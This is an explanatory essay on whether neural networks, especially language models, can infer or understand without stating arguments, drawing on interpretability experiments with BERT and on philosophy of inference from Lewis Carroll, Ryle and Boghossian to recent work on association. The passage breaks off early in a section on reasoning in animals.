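# Can deep-learning systems reason or understand without stating an argument?

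## What counts as reasoning, understanding and argument

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs called neural networks learn from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Neural networks play chess, predict the shapes of proteins and write text, and often give correct answers without giving reasons. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether such answers can come from reasoning or show understanding, and about whether reasoning and understanding need anything like an argument.

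Suppose a chess network receives the position of the pieces as a list of numbers and scores each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest score. That move captures a knight and wins the game. The network outputs no argument for the move, but a human player who chose it could give one: the knight on f6 is the only piece guarding h7; if White captures it, Black cannot stop mate on h7; so White should capture it.

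That move raises three separate questions. Did the network infer it, that is, reach it from the position by steps that supported it? Does the network understand chess? Does inferring or understanding require words? In people, at least, inference and understanding don't always occur together. A schoolchild who has memorised "turn the second fraction upside down and multiply" can infer the right result with very little understanding of division. A grandmaster who understands a position well may still move on a hunch when short of time.

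A proposition is something that can be true or false and that a sentence can state. "The knight guards h7" and its French translation state the same proposition. A propositional argument is a set of stated premises that someone offers in support of a stated conclusion, like the defence of the capture above. An inference is a step from some mental or internal states to another that they support. Mere association doesn't count, as when a song reminds someone of the summer they first heard it. Inferences happen inside a reasoner and arguments happen in speech or on paper, so either can occur without the other. For example, people regularly write down arguments for decisions they reached on different grounds. The dispute over what else an inference needs goes back to a regress that Lewis Carroll described.

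Many language models now write a passage of text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Whether they actually reach the answer through that text is a separate question. The chess network writes no text, so any inference in it must take place in its numerical computations.

### Inside a neural network

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The network takes three whole numbers, say 2, 3 and 4. Each of three neurons in the middle multiplies the inputs by its own weights and adds the results. The first has weights 1, 1 and 0, so it computes 2 + 3 = 5. The second has weights 1, 1 and 1 and computes 9. The third has weights 0, 0 and 1 and computes 4. The output neuron multiplies these three results by 0, 1 and 0 and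 adds them to get 9, the correct sum of the inputs.

The weights stay fixed while the network runs, but its activations, here the numbers 5, 9 and 4, change with every input. Each rank of neurons is a layer, and one run from input to output is a forward pass. Real networks are far larger, and their neurons also apply a simple non-linear function after adding up their inputs, such as turning every negative number into zero. Without that function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

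Developers train a large network rather than setting its weights by hand. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the computer scientist Stratos Idreos describes how a network learns to spot tumours in medical images. The weights start out random. The developers feed in hundreds of images that they know contain tumours and hundreds that they know do not. Wherever the output is wrong, they change the weights a little, until the outputs are right. An optimisation algorithm makes these changes, guided by a score of how wrong the outputs are.

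A language model is a network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During its main training, it learns to assign a probability to every token that might come next. To do this, the dominant design, the transformer, starts with a generic list of numbers for each token. At every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from the other tokens, so that the list for "it" comes to reflect the noun that "it" refers to (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026).

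### Reading an activation and changing it

Researchers have two main ways to find out what such lists of numbers do, and English grammar illustrates both. A verb agrees in number with its subject, so after "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Modern models pass tests of this kind, and some of the evidence is hard to explain by copying. Millière and Buckner cite models trained only on text in which subject and verb were adjacent, which still got agreement right when many words separated the two.

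One method is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a feature off a network's activations. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, built probes for BERT, an older language model that fills in a blanked-out word. BERT represents each token at each layer by 768 values. The probe multiplies each value by its own weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the word is singular. For visible nouns and verbs, the probes recovered grammatical number almost perfectly at every layer. For a blanked-out verb, they could recover nothing at the input, since a blank has no grammatical number, but the information built up layer by layer and was nearly complete by the middle of the network.

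Finding a value with a probe suggests that the network uses it, but doesn't prove it. In the little adding network, a probe can read the sum of the first two inputs, 5, from one of the middle neurons with perfect accuracy. But the output neuron multiplies that value by zero, so the network would give the same answers without the middle neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that in larger networks, a probe may be picking up "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later part of the network uses.

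In a causal intervention, researchers test whether a network uses some information by changing it and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Lasri and colleagues trained a probe to find the direction that carries grammatical number in BERT's activations, removed that direction, and repeated the process with new probes until no such probe could recover number. BERT's subject-verb agreement got worse as more of the information was lost. Erasing number at the noun did harm only up to the eighth layer, and erasing it at the verb did harm only after the ninth, which is consistent with the information moving from noun to verb. Erasing the direction that carries number in verbs had little effect when they did it at the noun.

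Damage is weaker evidence than control, however, because almost any rough treatment of a network will damage it. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, therefore tried to reverse the subject's number instead of deleting it. They wrote the activations as a vector h, found the part of h that lies along a few "number directions", and computed

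new h = old h − α × (the part of h along the number directions).

Setting α = 1 removes the information about the subject's number, so the model should do about as well as chance. Setting α = 2 turns the vector into its mirror image, as if the subject had the opposite number, so the model should be systematically wrong. The largest effect came with α = 5 and eight directions. Intervening at every word position in the eighth layer took BERT's verbs from 91.7% correct to 84.6% incorrect. The same intervention left predictions for words other than nouns and verbs intact, whereas altering eight random directions made those predictions far worse.

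The result also holds for language models larger and newer than BERT. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found a single axis governing subject-verb agreement in each of six language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. For "The key next to the cabinets", flipping that axis cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. With the axis flipped throughout a longer passage, one model continued the opening of the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal".

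Probes and interventions can disagree in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count black shapes. In the last layers, a probe on the patches that contain a shape recovers the total with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those patches' activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image leaves the network's answer at one. In the middle layers, a probe on the same patches is much less accurate, but the transplant does change the answer.

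Intervening on a feature can change a model's output even when the model does not normally use that feature for the task. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found an example in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, where they split the activations of a small model into thousands of separate features. Some features marked plural nouns but had no effect on the verb when altered, which is the familiar problem with probes. Another feature pushed the model strongly towards plural verbs whenever they switched it on at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog sees". Without intervention, though, that feature followed the number of the other noun ("dog") rather than the subject ("man"), so the model was not using it to match the verb to the subject. They concluded that a feature should both change the output when altered and have ordinary values that differ between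 singular and plural sentences.

In subject-verb agreement, there is good evidence that an internal state carries the subject's number and causes the choice of verb. Whether the step from that state to "are" counts as an inference depends on how strictly one defines the term. It is not a propositional argument, because nobody has stated anything.

### Two accounts of understanding

There is even less agreement about understanding. "There's definitely no consensus," the researcher Keyon Vafa told the Harvard Gazette, about what it would mean for something to understand. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, sort the available positions with the help of two imaginary programs. Both take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP is a table of past observations: so many seconds, so many metres. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where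 g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance and the recorded measurements do not. (The percentages are as imaginary as the programs.)

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who disagree about whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP for its score. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP's table contains only instances of that relation. Both scientists know all the facts about the two programs but disagree about what understanding is.

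Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding is having the right internal representations or procedures. Much of the current interest in "world models", internal representations that preserve the structure of some domain and that the system uses, fits this account. The account easily explains what is wrong with LOOK-UP. It is harder to say which internal properties count and how to treat those the system doesn't use. A student whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it does not obviously understand gravitation. The neuron multiplied by zero raises the same problem, so anyone who holds a model-based account should want evidence from interventions as well as probes.

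On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do across a suitable range of tasks, whatever goes on inside it. A defender of this account can still prefer EQUATION to LOOK-UP, because EQUATION can compute an answer for a time that is not in the table and LOOK-UP cannot. The two accounts lead to clearly different conclusions only when the table is so large that it never runs out, as in a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined. The main difficulty for the ability-based account is inferring an ability from a finite set of observed successes. If EQUATION does well on objects in a vacuum, does it understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum? More tests narrow this down, but an ability always covers more cases than anyone has tested, which is one reason researchers end up examining a system's internals.

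Philosophers have a well-developed suggestion for choosing the tests. Woodward (1997) held that a good explanation shows both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed under different conditions, and so allows one to answer a range of "what if things had been different?" questions. Chen and colleagues apply this idea to understanding. If asked how far the object would have fallen in 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns about 31 metres, while LOOK-UP can answer only if someone once took that measurement. Anyone who can change g in the formula can also work out the answer for the Moon, but EQUATION as described accepts only a time, so it cannot answer questions about the Moon or thicker air. The test shows what a system understands and how far, which seems more useful than a yes or a no. It also fits both accounts, since good answers are evidence of the right model for Dr Decode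 and can be part of the understanding itself on an ability-based account.

Some philosophers add a requirement about causal history. Suppose an image network sorts a picture into "class 949". On this view, the classification is about strawberries because the training images were photographs of strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. Or suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, and that another patient with the same name and similar troubles would have left the program in the same state. If it seems wrong to say that the program understands the other patient, whom it has never met, then what it understands must depend partly on its history. This requirement can even favour LOOK-UP, at least for a modest subject matter, since its entries may be measurements of real objects falling through air.

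The other addition is conscious experience. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who says that her daughter, aged 13, doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not experienced love, even if she knows the word. Experience seems most relevant to understanding people, such as someone who is grieving. It seems much less relevant to understanding falling bodies, where it does not help distinguish EQUATION from LOOK-UP. There is also no accepted way to measure it. Even people sympathetic to this addition can hold that experience is only a cause of understanding. Perhaps a person has to have loved to build the right model of love, but understanding love consists of having that model.

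### Two short answers that fail

A single correct output, such as a winning capture in chess, is very little evidence of understanding, because programs that work differently can give the same answer. LOOK-UP and EQUATION both answer correctly for any time that is in the table and for which air resistance is negligible, so no one could tell from that answer which program produced it. Similarly, a program that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun gets "The key to the cabinet is" right and "The keys to the cabinet are" wrong. It relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer on a test but is not what the task is about, and a test made up only of sentences like the first would never expose it. A wrong answer doesn't prove a lack of understanding either, since, as Millière and Buckner note, things unrelated to the ability in question can interfere with it. Many outputs on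 well-chosen new cases, however, are strong evidence of whether a system understands.

The opposite short answer is that a network cannot reason or understand because "it is only matrix multiplication", a matrix being a grid of numbers such as a layer's weights. This description is nearly right, though it leaves out the non-linear functions, but it doesn't show that a network cannot reason or understand. A network with random weights, which produces gibberish, does the same kind of arithmetic as a trained one that gets its verbs right. LOOK-UP can also be done by matrix multiplication (multiplying the table by a list that has a 1 for the wanted row and 0 everywhere else), and EQUATION is arithmetic too. Because the description fits all of these, it cannot settle the disagreement between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, which was about how they differ.

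Millière and Buckner identify a closely related mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy: concluding that, because a language model was trained to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. The training goal explains how the weights got their values, but not what they now compute. In the case of subject-verb agreement, they turned out to compute, among other things, a variable for whether the subject is singular or plural, which nobody had put there. A critic may mean something stronger, that no arithmetic could amount to understanding, which is close to what John Searle tried to show with his Chinese room. That is a claim about what understanding is, and it needs a defence beyond the observation that the model multiplies numbers.

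## Lewis Carroll's regress and the accounts of inference it produced

Lewis Carroll, best known for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, was also a mathematician and logician. In 1895 the journal *Mind* published his *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue in which Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and sits on its back with a notebook. The Tortoise asks him to write down a fragment of a proof from Euclid. In simpler words than Carroll's, it runs:

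(A) Two things that both equal a third thing equal each other.

(B) These two sides of the triangle both equal a third thing.

(Z) These two sides equal each other.

Anyone who accepts A and B must, it seems, accept Z. The Tortoise accepts A and B, but it does not yet accept a further proposition:

(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

It challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant C, and the Tortoise gladly does so once C is in the notebook. Achilles now thinks that Z must follow from A, B and C. But that, the Tortoise points out, is another "if" statement, which it might fail to see:

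(D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

So Achilles writes down D as well. The Tortoise grants it and asks what happens if it still refuses Z. Achilles says that Logic would then take it by the throat. The Tortoise replies that whatever Logic has to tell it is worth writing down, so Achilles has to add E. Some months later the two are still there, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps written, with several million to come.

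Adding premises doesn't help because Z already followed from A and B. Adding C gives a slightly different argument that uses modus ponens, the rule that lets us conclude Q from "P" and "if P, then Q". Someone still has to apply that rule to reach Z, and D only adds a sentence describing that step. After n additions, the notebook contains n + 2 premises, but the Tortoise still hasn't inferred Z from them.

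Carroll does not explain in the dialogue what the puzzle is meant to show, and his only known comments on its purpose are in his letters to the editor of *Mind*. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a collection of papers named after the dialogue, report that nobody replied in print during Carroll's lifetime and that philosophers have still not agreed on a solution. In one attempted solution, Achilles writes down a permission to infer Z from A, B and this very permission, so that he needs no further entry. Simchen explains in *Rules and Self-Citation* that a sceptic can answer by distinguishing between accepting a rule as a guide to action and accepting it merely as true. The Tortoise could then accept the permission as true and still not act on it. Simchen arrives at a different view, in which rules are representations of behaviour that people use for various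 theoretical and practical purposes.

### Ryle's regress

Half a century after Carroll, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle found the same problem in the popular view that an action is intelligent because the person first considers some true propositions about how to do it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), he argued that people can also consider propositions stupidly. If considering them intelligently requires an earlier act of considering, then no intelligent act could ever begin.

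One of Ryle's examples is a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can. The opponent learns them all by heart. He may still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and can't apply it. A further maxim about how to apply maxims would only give him one more thing to apply. Ryle's other example moves Carroll's puzzle to a classroom. A pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but not that one follows from the other. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true, and he recites this along with the rest, but Ryle says that he "considers reasons, but he fails to reason."

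Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is an ability, like knowing how to cook, rather than knowledge of an extra fact. He called the rules the "rails" of a person's thinking, not extra stops along the line. Good chess players, for example, observe tactical principles without thinking of them.

Carroll's and Ryle's regresses show that every reasoner must at some point take a step without first stating that the step is allowed. Even a grandmaster must do this, so the fact that the chess network in the previous section states no rule that allows its capture doesn't by itself show that it didn't infer the move.

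The regresses do not show that every unstated step is an inference. Sneezing at pepper, for example, is an unstated response but not an inference. Ryle distinguished drill from training. A circus seal can be drilled to perform complicated tricks perfectly without any intelligence, whereas a soldier who learns to read maps also learns what mistakes are and how to correct them. It is not obvious whether a neural network is drilled or trained in Ryle's sense, because its errors are corrected as it learns, but by an optimisation algorithm rather than by the network itself.

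### The taking condition

The most discussed account of what makes an unstated step an inference comes from Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, uses "inference" to mean the psychological transition from one belief to another, not an argument. Boghossian (2014) proposed the taking condition, under which a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of that.

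Suppose a woman remembers that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet, while in a man any thought of rain triggers the belief that somebody is following him. In both people one belief causes another, but only the woman infers, because only she takes the first belief to support the second. Requiring this for inference also helps explain why people hold one another responsible for reasoning badly, since taking one belief to support another is something a person does and can do carelessly.

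Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think this requirement is too strong. Millière and Buckner report the complaint that such accounts exclude much of the reasoning that may happen unconsciously or in animals. Boghossian denies that taking requires thoughts about one's own thoughts, but in 2018 he acknowledged that quick, effortless inferences, such as his example about rain, seem to involve no taking state, although an adult would be capable of one. If inference can occur without taking even in this standard example, then either the condition does not cover all inferences or taking must be much less demanding than it first sounded.

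A deeper objection is that the condition restarts Carroll's regress. Marcus, in *Inference as Consciousness of Necessity*, shows that this happens even though taking the premises to support the conclusion need not mean adding a premise. The woman appreciates that last night's rain supports the conclusion that the streets are wet, and this appreciation moves her to draw it. If it moves her blindly, as a tap below the knee moves the leg, she is no better off than the man who thinks somebody is following him. If it doesn't, she must also appreciate that the rain, together with the fact that it supports the conclusion, supports the conclusion. The same two options then arise for this second appreciation. Anyone who stops the series at some point admits that an appreciation can move someone without a further one behind it, and so gives up the reason for requiring the first.

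Marcus wants to keep the condition, and he tries to avoid the regress by appealing to what it takes to understand a proposition. Someone who fully understands "it's raining and it's not raining" knows that it can't be true without checking it against a separate belief about contradictions. People do hold contradictory beliefs, but only when they fail to bring the two together, like the absent-minded professor who packs her children's school lunches while fuming that the school is closed. Marcus argues that, in the same way, understanding the premises of a simple inference can be enough to bring someone to its conclusion, with no extra thought. This is most convincing where the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Dark clouds support the belief that it will rain, but a person can understand everything about the clouds and still be undecided about whether it will rain.

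Others would drop the taking condition. Wright (2012) recommended this in a reply to Boghossian, arguing partly from a comparison between inference and rational action. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, grants that the idea of taking may be coherent, but argues that it cannot explain all the knowledge people ordinarily think they gain by inference.

The condition comes close to ruling out reasoning in artificial networks, because it concerns beliefs, and whether even language models have beliefs is controversial. Millière and Buckner note that if language models have none, they cannot reason in this demanding sense. An experiment on a network's activations could then change that conclusion only if it first showed that some of those activations were beliefs.

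### Being answerable for reasons

The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom tried to explain the difference between inference and mere causation by what people can demand of one another. Sellars held that when we call someone's state knowledge, we place it in a "space of reasons", in which she must be able to justify what she says. Brandom developed this into a theory of language in which someone who makes an assertion takes on a commitment, and must give reasons for it or withdraw it if others challenge it. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as any child, but the child also treats "it's red" as a reason to say "it's coloured" and not to say "it's green".

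On this view, a rule of inference belongs to a shared practice before anyone writes it down. By accepting A and B, the Tortoise has committed itself to Z, and no further premise is missing. Achilles is entitled to hold it to that commitment whether or not it feels compelled to accept Z.

A grandmaster who plays on a hunch can meet this standard because she can respond to challenges to the move afterwards, which the chess network has no way to do. Language models are harder to classify. They defend and withdraw claims when a user challenges them, but their commitments are odd in that a model that withdraws a claim in one conversation will typically make it again in the next, unless its developers have given it some form of memory.

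Answerability also gives little evidence of how an answer came about, since people can defend decisions they reached on other grounds. Brandom can accept this, because his theory concerns a speaker's standing among other speakers, not the causes of what she says. But determining whether a network's internal steps amount to inference requires an account of the steps themselves.

### Rules built into the system

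Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum offered such an account in 2018. They call the most basic form of inference a bare inferential transition and set three conditions for it, which Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) quote in full in *How LLMs Might Think*. The two mental states must be discursive, meaning built from parts as sentences are. The system's architecture must contain a rule that applies to the states because of how their parts are arranged. And no other factor may intervene to cause the transition. The account does not require awareness of the rule.

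Their example of a rule is modus ponens:

F(X)

If F(X), then G(X)

Therefore G(X)

A mind that contains "the chair is black" and "if the chair is black, then the chair is hot" will move by a rule to "the chair is hot". The same rule takes it from "the couch is brown" and "if the couch is brown, then the couch is old" to "the couch is old". The rule depends on how the parts are arranged, whatever "black" or "brown" means. Someone who has often burned himself on black chairs might also go from the thought of a black chair to the thought of heat because the two are linked in his memory. This associative transition would give him the same conclusion about the chair, but it wouldn't help him conclude that the couch is old.

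This answers Carroll in much the way that Ryle did, but adds a mechanism. The rule is part of how the system gets from premises to conclusions and is never itself a premise, so the system does not have to accept it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that such a rule already fills much of the role that Boghossian gave to taking. They reserve the name "rich inferential transition" for steps that the thinker is also disposed to endorse.

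A rule is "built in" to a mind if it would correctly describe every transition within its scope, were the mind to make no performance errors. A tired or distracted mind may have the rule built in and seldom follow it, and another mind may act in line with the rule from habit without having it built in, so behaviour alone is weak evidence either way. Millière and Buckner describe the rule as a logical one geared towards preserving truth. Gottlieb and colleagues find no such restriction, so that a mind could also make bare inferential transitions by a bad rule, such as one leading from "the chair is hot" and "if the chair is black, then the chair is hot" to "the chair is black".

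The philosopher Nicholas Shea draws a broader distinction, which does not depend on sentence-like states. As Millière and Buckner present it, a content-specific computation is valid only because of the particular contents it connects. Examples include a network continuing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", or mapping a certain pattern of pixels to the label "dog", as it has learned to do. A non-content-specific computation, such as modus ponens, applies the same procedure whatever its inputs are about. Conventional computer programs perform many such computations. A spreadsheet can sort any list of names alphabetically, but few people would say that it reasons, so non-content-specific computation seems necessary for formal reasoning but not sufficient. Cameron Buckner's account, designed with animals in mind, is less demanding and counts some judgments of similarity as inferences.

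These accounts differ on subject-verb agreement, the best-understood computation in the previous section. In BERT, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on a few directions in the activations that carry the subject's number. The same directions are used for "keys", "dogs" and "senators", so the step is at least not a memorised link between particular nouns and verbs, and in that respect it is non-content-specific. It is probably not a bare inferential transition, because a direction that stands for "plural" is not built from parts as a sentence is. "The subject is plural, so the verb should be plural" is our description of what the network does, and nobody has found that structure inside it. There is also no sign that BERT takes the subject's number to support its choice of verb, or that it could answer for that choice.

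### Do language models think only by association?

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang (2024) argue in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think* that language models do not think, using two conditionals about ChatGPT. The first is that if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are by nature rational. The second is that if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. If both are true, ChatGPT does not think.

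Gottlieb and colleagues call a thinker "rational" if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the premise beliefs entail or confirm the conclusion. According to them, a language model's inferences would be incorrect because its premise beliefs would always be about patterns of English words, whereas its conclusions would be about the world. For example, it would infer "Paris is the capital of France" from something like "the word 'Paris' usually follows 'the capital of France is'", which confuses a word with the city it names. If the conclusions were also about words, the inferences might be correct, but the model would be thinking only about words.

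This part of the argument looks vulnerable because facts about words can be good evidence about the world. A historian who finds the same date for a battle in forty independent chronicles has learned something about the chronicles and, most likely, about the battle. The argument also depends on the model's internal states concerning only text, and whether they do is a question for experiment.

Gottlieb and colleagues attack the other conditional, that a thinker must be rational, arguing that a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who marks a step in a proof as invalid concludes that the student made a poor inference, not that the student made none. This holds on quite different theories of inference, because a person can wrongly take her premises to support her conclusion, and a mind can have a bad rule built into it. Inferring badly is still thinking, so if language models really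 were irrational, they would be thinkers.

The reply works well for a student who is sometimes wrong. Stoljar and Zhang had in mind a creature that never responds correctly to its evidence, and it is harder to say why that creature's transitions are bad inferences rather than noise. Gottlieb and colleagues would appeal to the process and count a transition as an inference if the same kind of taking occurs or a bad rule operates. But that requires some independent evidence of the process.

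Gottlieb and colleagues themselves propose that language models are neither rational nor irrational, and that if the models think at all, they probably think only by association. To make this testable, they adopt Mandelbaum's criterion that a mental transition is probably associative if extinction or counterconditioning can change it directly and reasons never can. Only these two processes change an association. In extinction, one half of the pair keeps occurring without the other, as when a bell rings repeatedly with no food until the dog stops salivating. In counterconditioning, the response acquires an opposite value, as when a dog gets a shock each time it tries to leave the yard. Reasons have no such effect. If someone vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and the smell makes him feel sick from then on, telling him that poison was to blame, and not the fish, does not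 stop the nausea.

Gottlieb and colleagues then go through four ways of changing what a language model does. One is to continue its original training. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would always follow "sleep" with "furiously". After training on all of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it might write "peacefully" instead, which they count as extinction.

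Another way is fine-tuning, a later round of training on a narrower goal. A model that learned from internet forums to answer "that's a stupid question" gets low scores for that answer from human raters, or from a second model that imitates them, and gradually stops giving it. They count this as counterconditioning, with the low score in the role of the shock.

Users can also adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less probable word. Gottlieb and colleagues disregard these adjustments because they do not target any particular transition. They compare them to electrodes that make a person think of food whenever he does arithmetic, which would reveal nothing about how he thought before.

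The remaining candidate for a rational intervention is conversation. A user can tell a model that it has made a mistake and explain why, and the model often changes its answer. It can also pick up a pattern from a few examples. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, it will pair 4 with 9, as the rule y = 2x + 1 requires. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning. Their conclusion doesn't follow if conversation is a rational intervention, so they need to show that it isn't.

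### Can a user give a model a reason?

Their main argument assumes that a rational intervention must supply a motivating reason, meaning one the thinker actually acts on. Health is a reason to eat vegetables, but a child who eats them only to please her parents is not acting on it. On the main theories, a consideration can be someone's motivating reason only if she believes it. Beliefs are standing states, so a language model would have to store them in its weights, which do not change during a conversation. So if a model holds that Baltimore is the capital of Texas and a user points out that Baltimore is not in Texas, the model cannot come to believe the correction and therefore cannot act on it as a reason.

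The weak point is the claim that a model can believe only what is stored in its weights. A patient with severe amnesia, who can no longer form lasting memories, might be told that her soup is too hot and wait before tasting it. She has clearly acted on a reason, although she will have forgotten the warning in ten minutes. Similarly, a user's correction changes a model's activations for as long as it remains in the input, and the grammar experiments showed that activations can determine what a model writes. Even if such a temporary state doesn't deserve the name "belief", frozen weights don't rule out passing judgements, which Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs.

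They could reply that the correction leaves the old transition intact, since the model has only received a different input and will name Baltimore again in a new conversation. This is true, but it is also true of people. A woman who infers from last night's rain that the street is wet will change her mind on learning that a tent covered the street. She still tends to infer wet streets from rain, but she now has an extra premise, and giving someone a reason usually means giving them an extra premise.

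Gottlieb and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, on which a rational intervention only has to redirect attention. They reply that attention can be rational or irrational only when an inference controls it, so we would first have to know whether the model makes inferences. They conclude that conversation at best adds no evidence either way. But that is not enough for their argument, which needs the premise that reasons do not change a model's transitions. We cannot tell whether that premise is true if we cannot tell whether conversation gives the model reasons.

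In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) experimentally compared the use of premises in the input with the use of knowledge in the weights. Their task was transitive inference. Someone who hears that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe can work out that Leo is taller than Zoe. Most people also know that windmills are larger than toasters, without having compared them or needing to work it out. Russin and colleagues predicted that the distance between items would have opposite effects on errors in the two kinds of question. If a learner has a stored scale of sizes, errors should fall with distance, because items far apart on the scale are easier to tell apart. If the learner works through stated premises link by link, errors should rise with distance, because there are more steps at which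 to make a mistake.

Forty human participants were more accurate on distant pairs in an order they had learned earlier, and less accurate on distant pairs when they had to rely on new premises. Fifteen of 18 language models showed the same two patterns when tested on familiar facts, such as the populations of countries, and on new premises about the heights of invented people.

In another experiment, Russin and colleagues trained small transformers on data in which one ordering was very frequent, then gave them premises that stated the reverse. When the transformers had to answer at once, they mostly followed the ordering from training, agreeing with the premises less often than chance except on neighbouring items. When they could first generate intermediate steps, their answers moved towards those the premises supported. The further apart the two items were, the more steps they needed.

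It is hard to describe this as extinction or counterconditioning, because the premises changed the answer while the weights stayed fixed, and the work required depended on how many links separated the items. But Russin and colleagues had trained these networks to produce intermediate steps, and a determined associationist could say that each step merely triggers the next. The experiment also provides weaker evidence of inference when the networks answered without intermediate steps, since prior knowledge then usually overrode the premises.

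A more direct test would give a model good and bad reasons, in similar words, to change an answer. If it has named Baltimore as the capital of Texas, it should change its answer when told that Baltimore is not in Texas, but not when told that Baltimore is not in Ohio. A model that changed its answer equally often in both cases would be responding to being corrected, not to the content of the correction.

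### Circuits for variables and syllogisms

Gottlieb and colleagues judge a transition by how it can be changed, and mostly leave aside what happens inside the network. The one piece of internal evidence they mention is a 2023 study by Gröndahl and colleagues, which suggests that transformers do not use variable binding, the ability to let a symbol stand for whatever value it is given. Sentence-like thought seems to need this ability, since the X in modus ponens has to stand for the chair in one case and the couch in another.

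A later experiment points the other way. In 2025 Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on short symbolic programs in which it had to follow chains of assignments. For example, a program might set a to 7, b to a, and c to b, then ask for the value of c. According to Millière and Buckner, some of the network's attention mechanisms learned to pass information from one position in the program to another along the chain, using the network's activations as a kind of memory with addresses. Causal interventions confirmed that the answer depends on this mechanism, which works the same way for any variables and values in the program. Early in training the network relied on shallow shortcuts tied to particular content, and the general procedure replaced them only later.

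This is a clear case of non-content-specific computation in Shea's sense, but it creates a problem for the associative criterion. The network acquired its procedure through ordinary training, and more training on different data could presumably destroy it, but argument could not. The procedure would therefore count as associative, although it does what associations are supposed to be unable to do. Gottlieb and colleagues claim only that their criterion makes association probable, so one such case does not refute them. But it does show that training that resembles conditioning can produce something that resembles a rule, so how a network learned a step is a poor guide to what kind of step it is.

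It is less clear whether the network makes bare inferential transitions. Its activations may lack the sentence-like structure that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require, and no one has shown that its procedure would survive in all the circumstances that "built in" implies. Following a chain of assignments is also a narrow task, which the network learned from artificial programs. A language model trained on ordinary text has many other ways to reach a likely answer.

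Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how language models handle syllogisms, such as "All mammals can fly; whales are mammals; so whales can fly". That argument is valid, even though its first premise and conclusion are false. Millière and Buckner report that language models can form a general circuit, a part of the network that handles such arguments whatever their subject. But world knowledge in other parts of the model can override this circuit, especially when logic and belief conflict.

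People are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if they find its conclusion believable, and Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found the same bias in language models. If this bias shows that the models don't really reason about syllogisms, it shows the same about people. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition, a mind can have a rule built in and often fail to follow it, so an override might be just a performance error. But that excuse fits any failure, including those of a system that has no rule, only a habit that covers some of the cases. To tell a rule from such a habit, researchers could suppress the competing world knowledge inside the model and check whether the circuit then gives the valid answer about whales, chairs and invented words alike.

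## Animals and people with aphasia: reasoning without language

Ancient writers credit Chrysippus, a Greek logician of the third century BC, with a story about a hunting dog. The dog is tracking its prey and comes to a place where three paths lead on. It sniffs the first and finds no scent, sniffs the second and finds none, and runs down the third without sniffing. It behaves as if it had reasoned like this:

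The prey took the first path, the second or the third.

It did not take the first or the second.

So it took the third.

Logicians call this a disjunctive syllogism, and its simplest form is "A or B; not A; therefore B". In 1615 John Preston, a Cambridge scholar, used the example of a similar hound to argue before King James that dogs use logic. In the account that the philosopher Andrew Aberdein quotes, the hound has the first premise in its mind and "smells out the minor [the other premise] with his nose".

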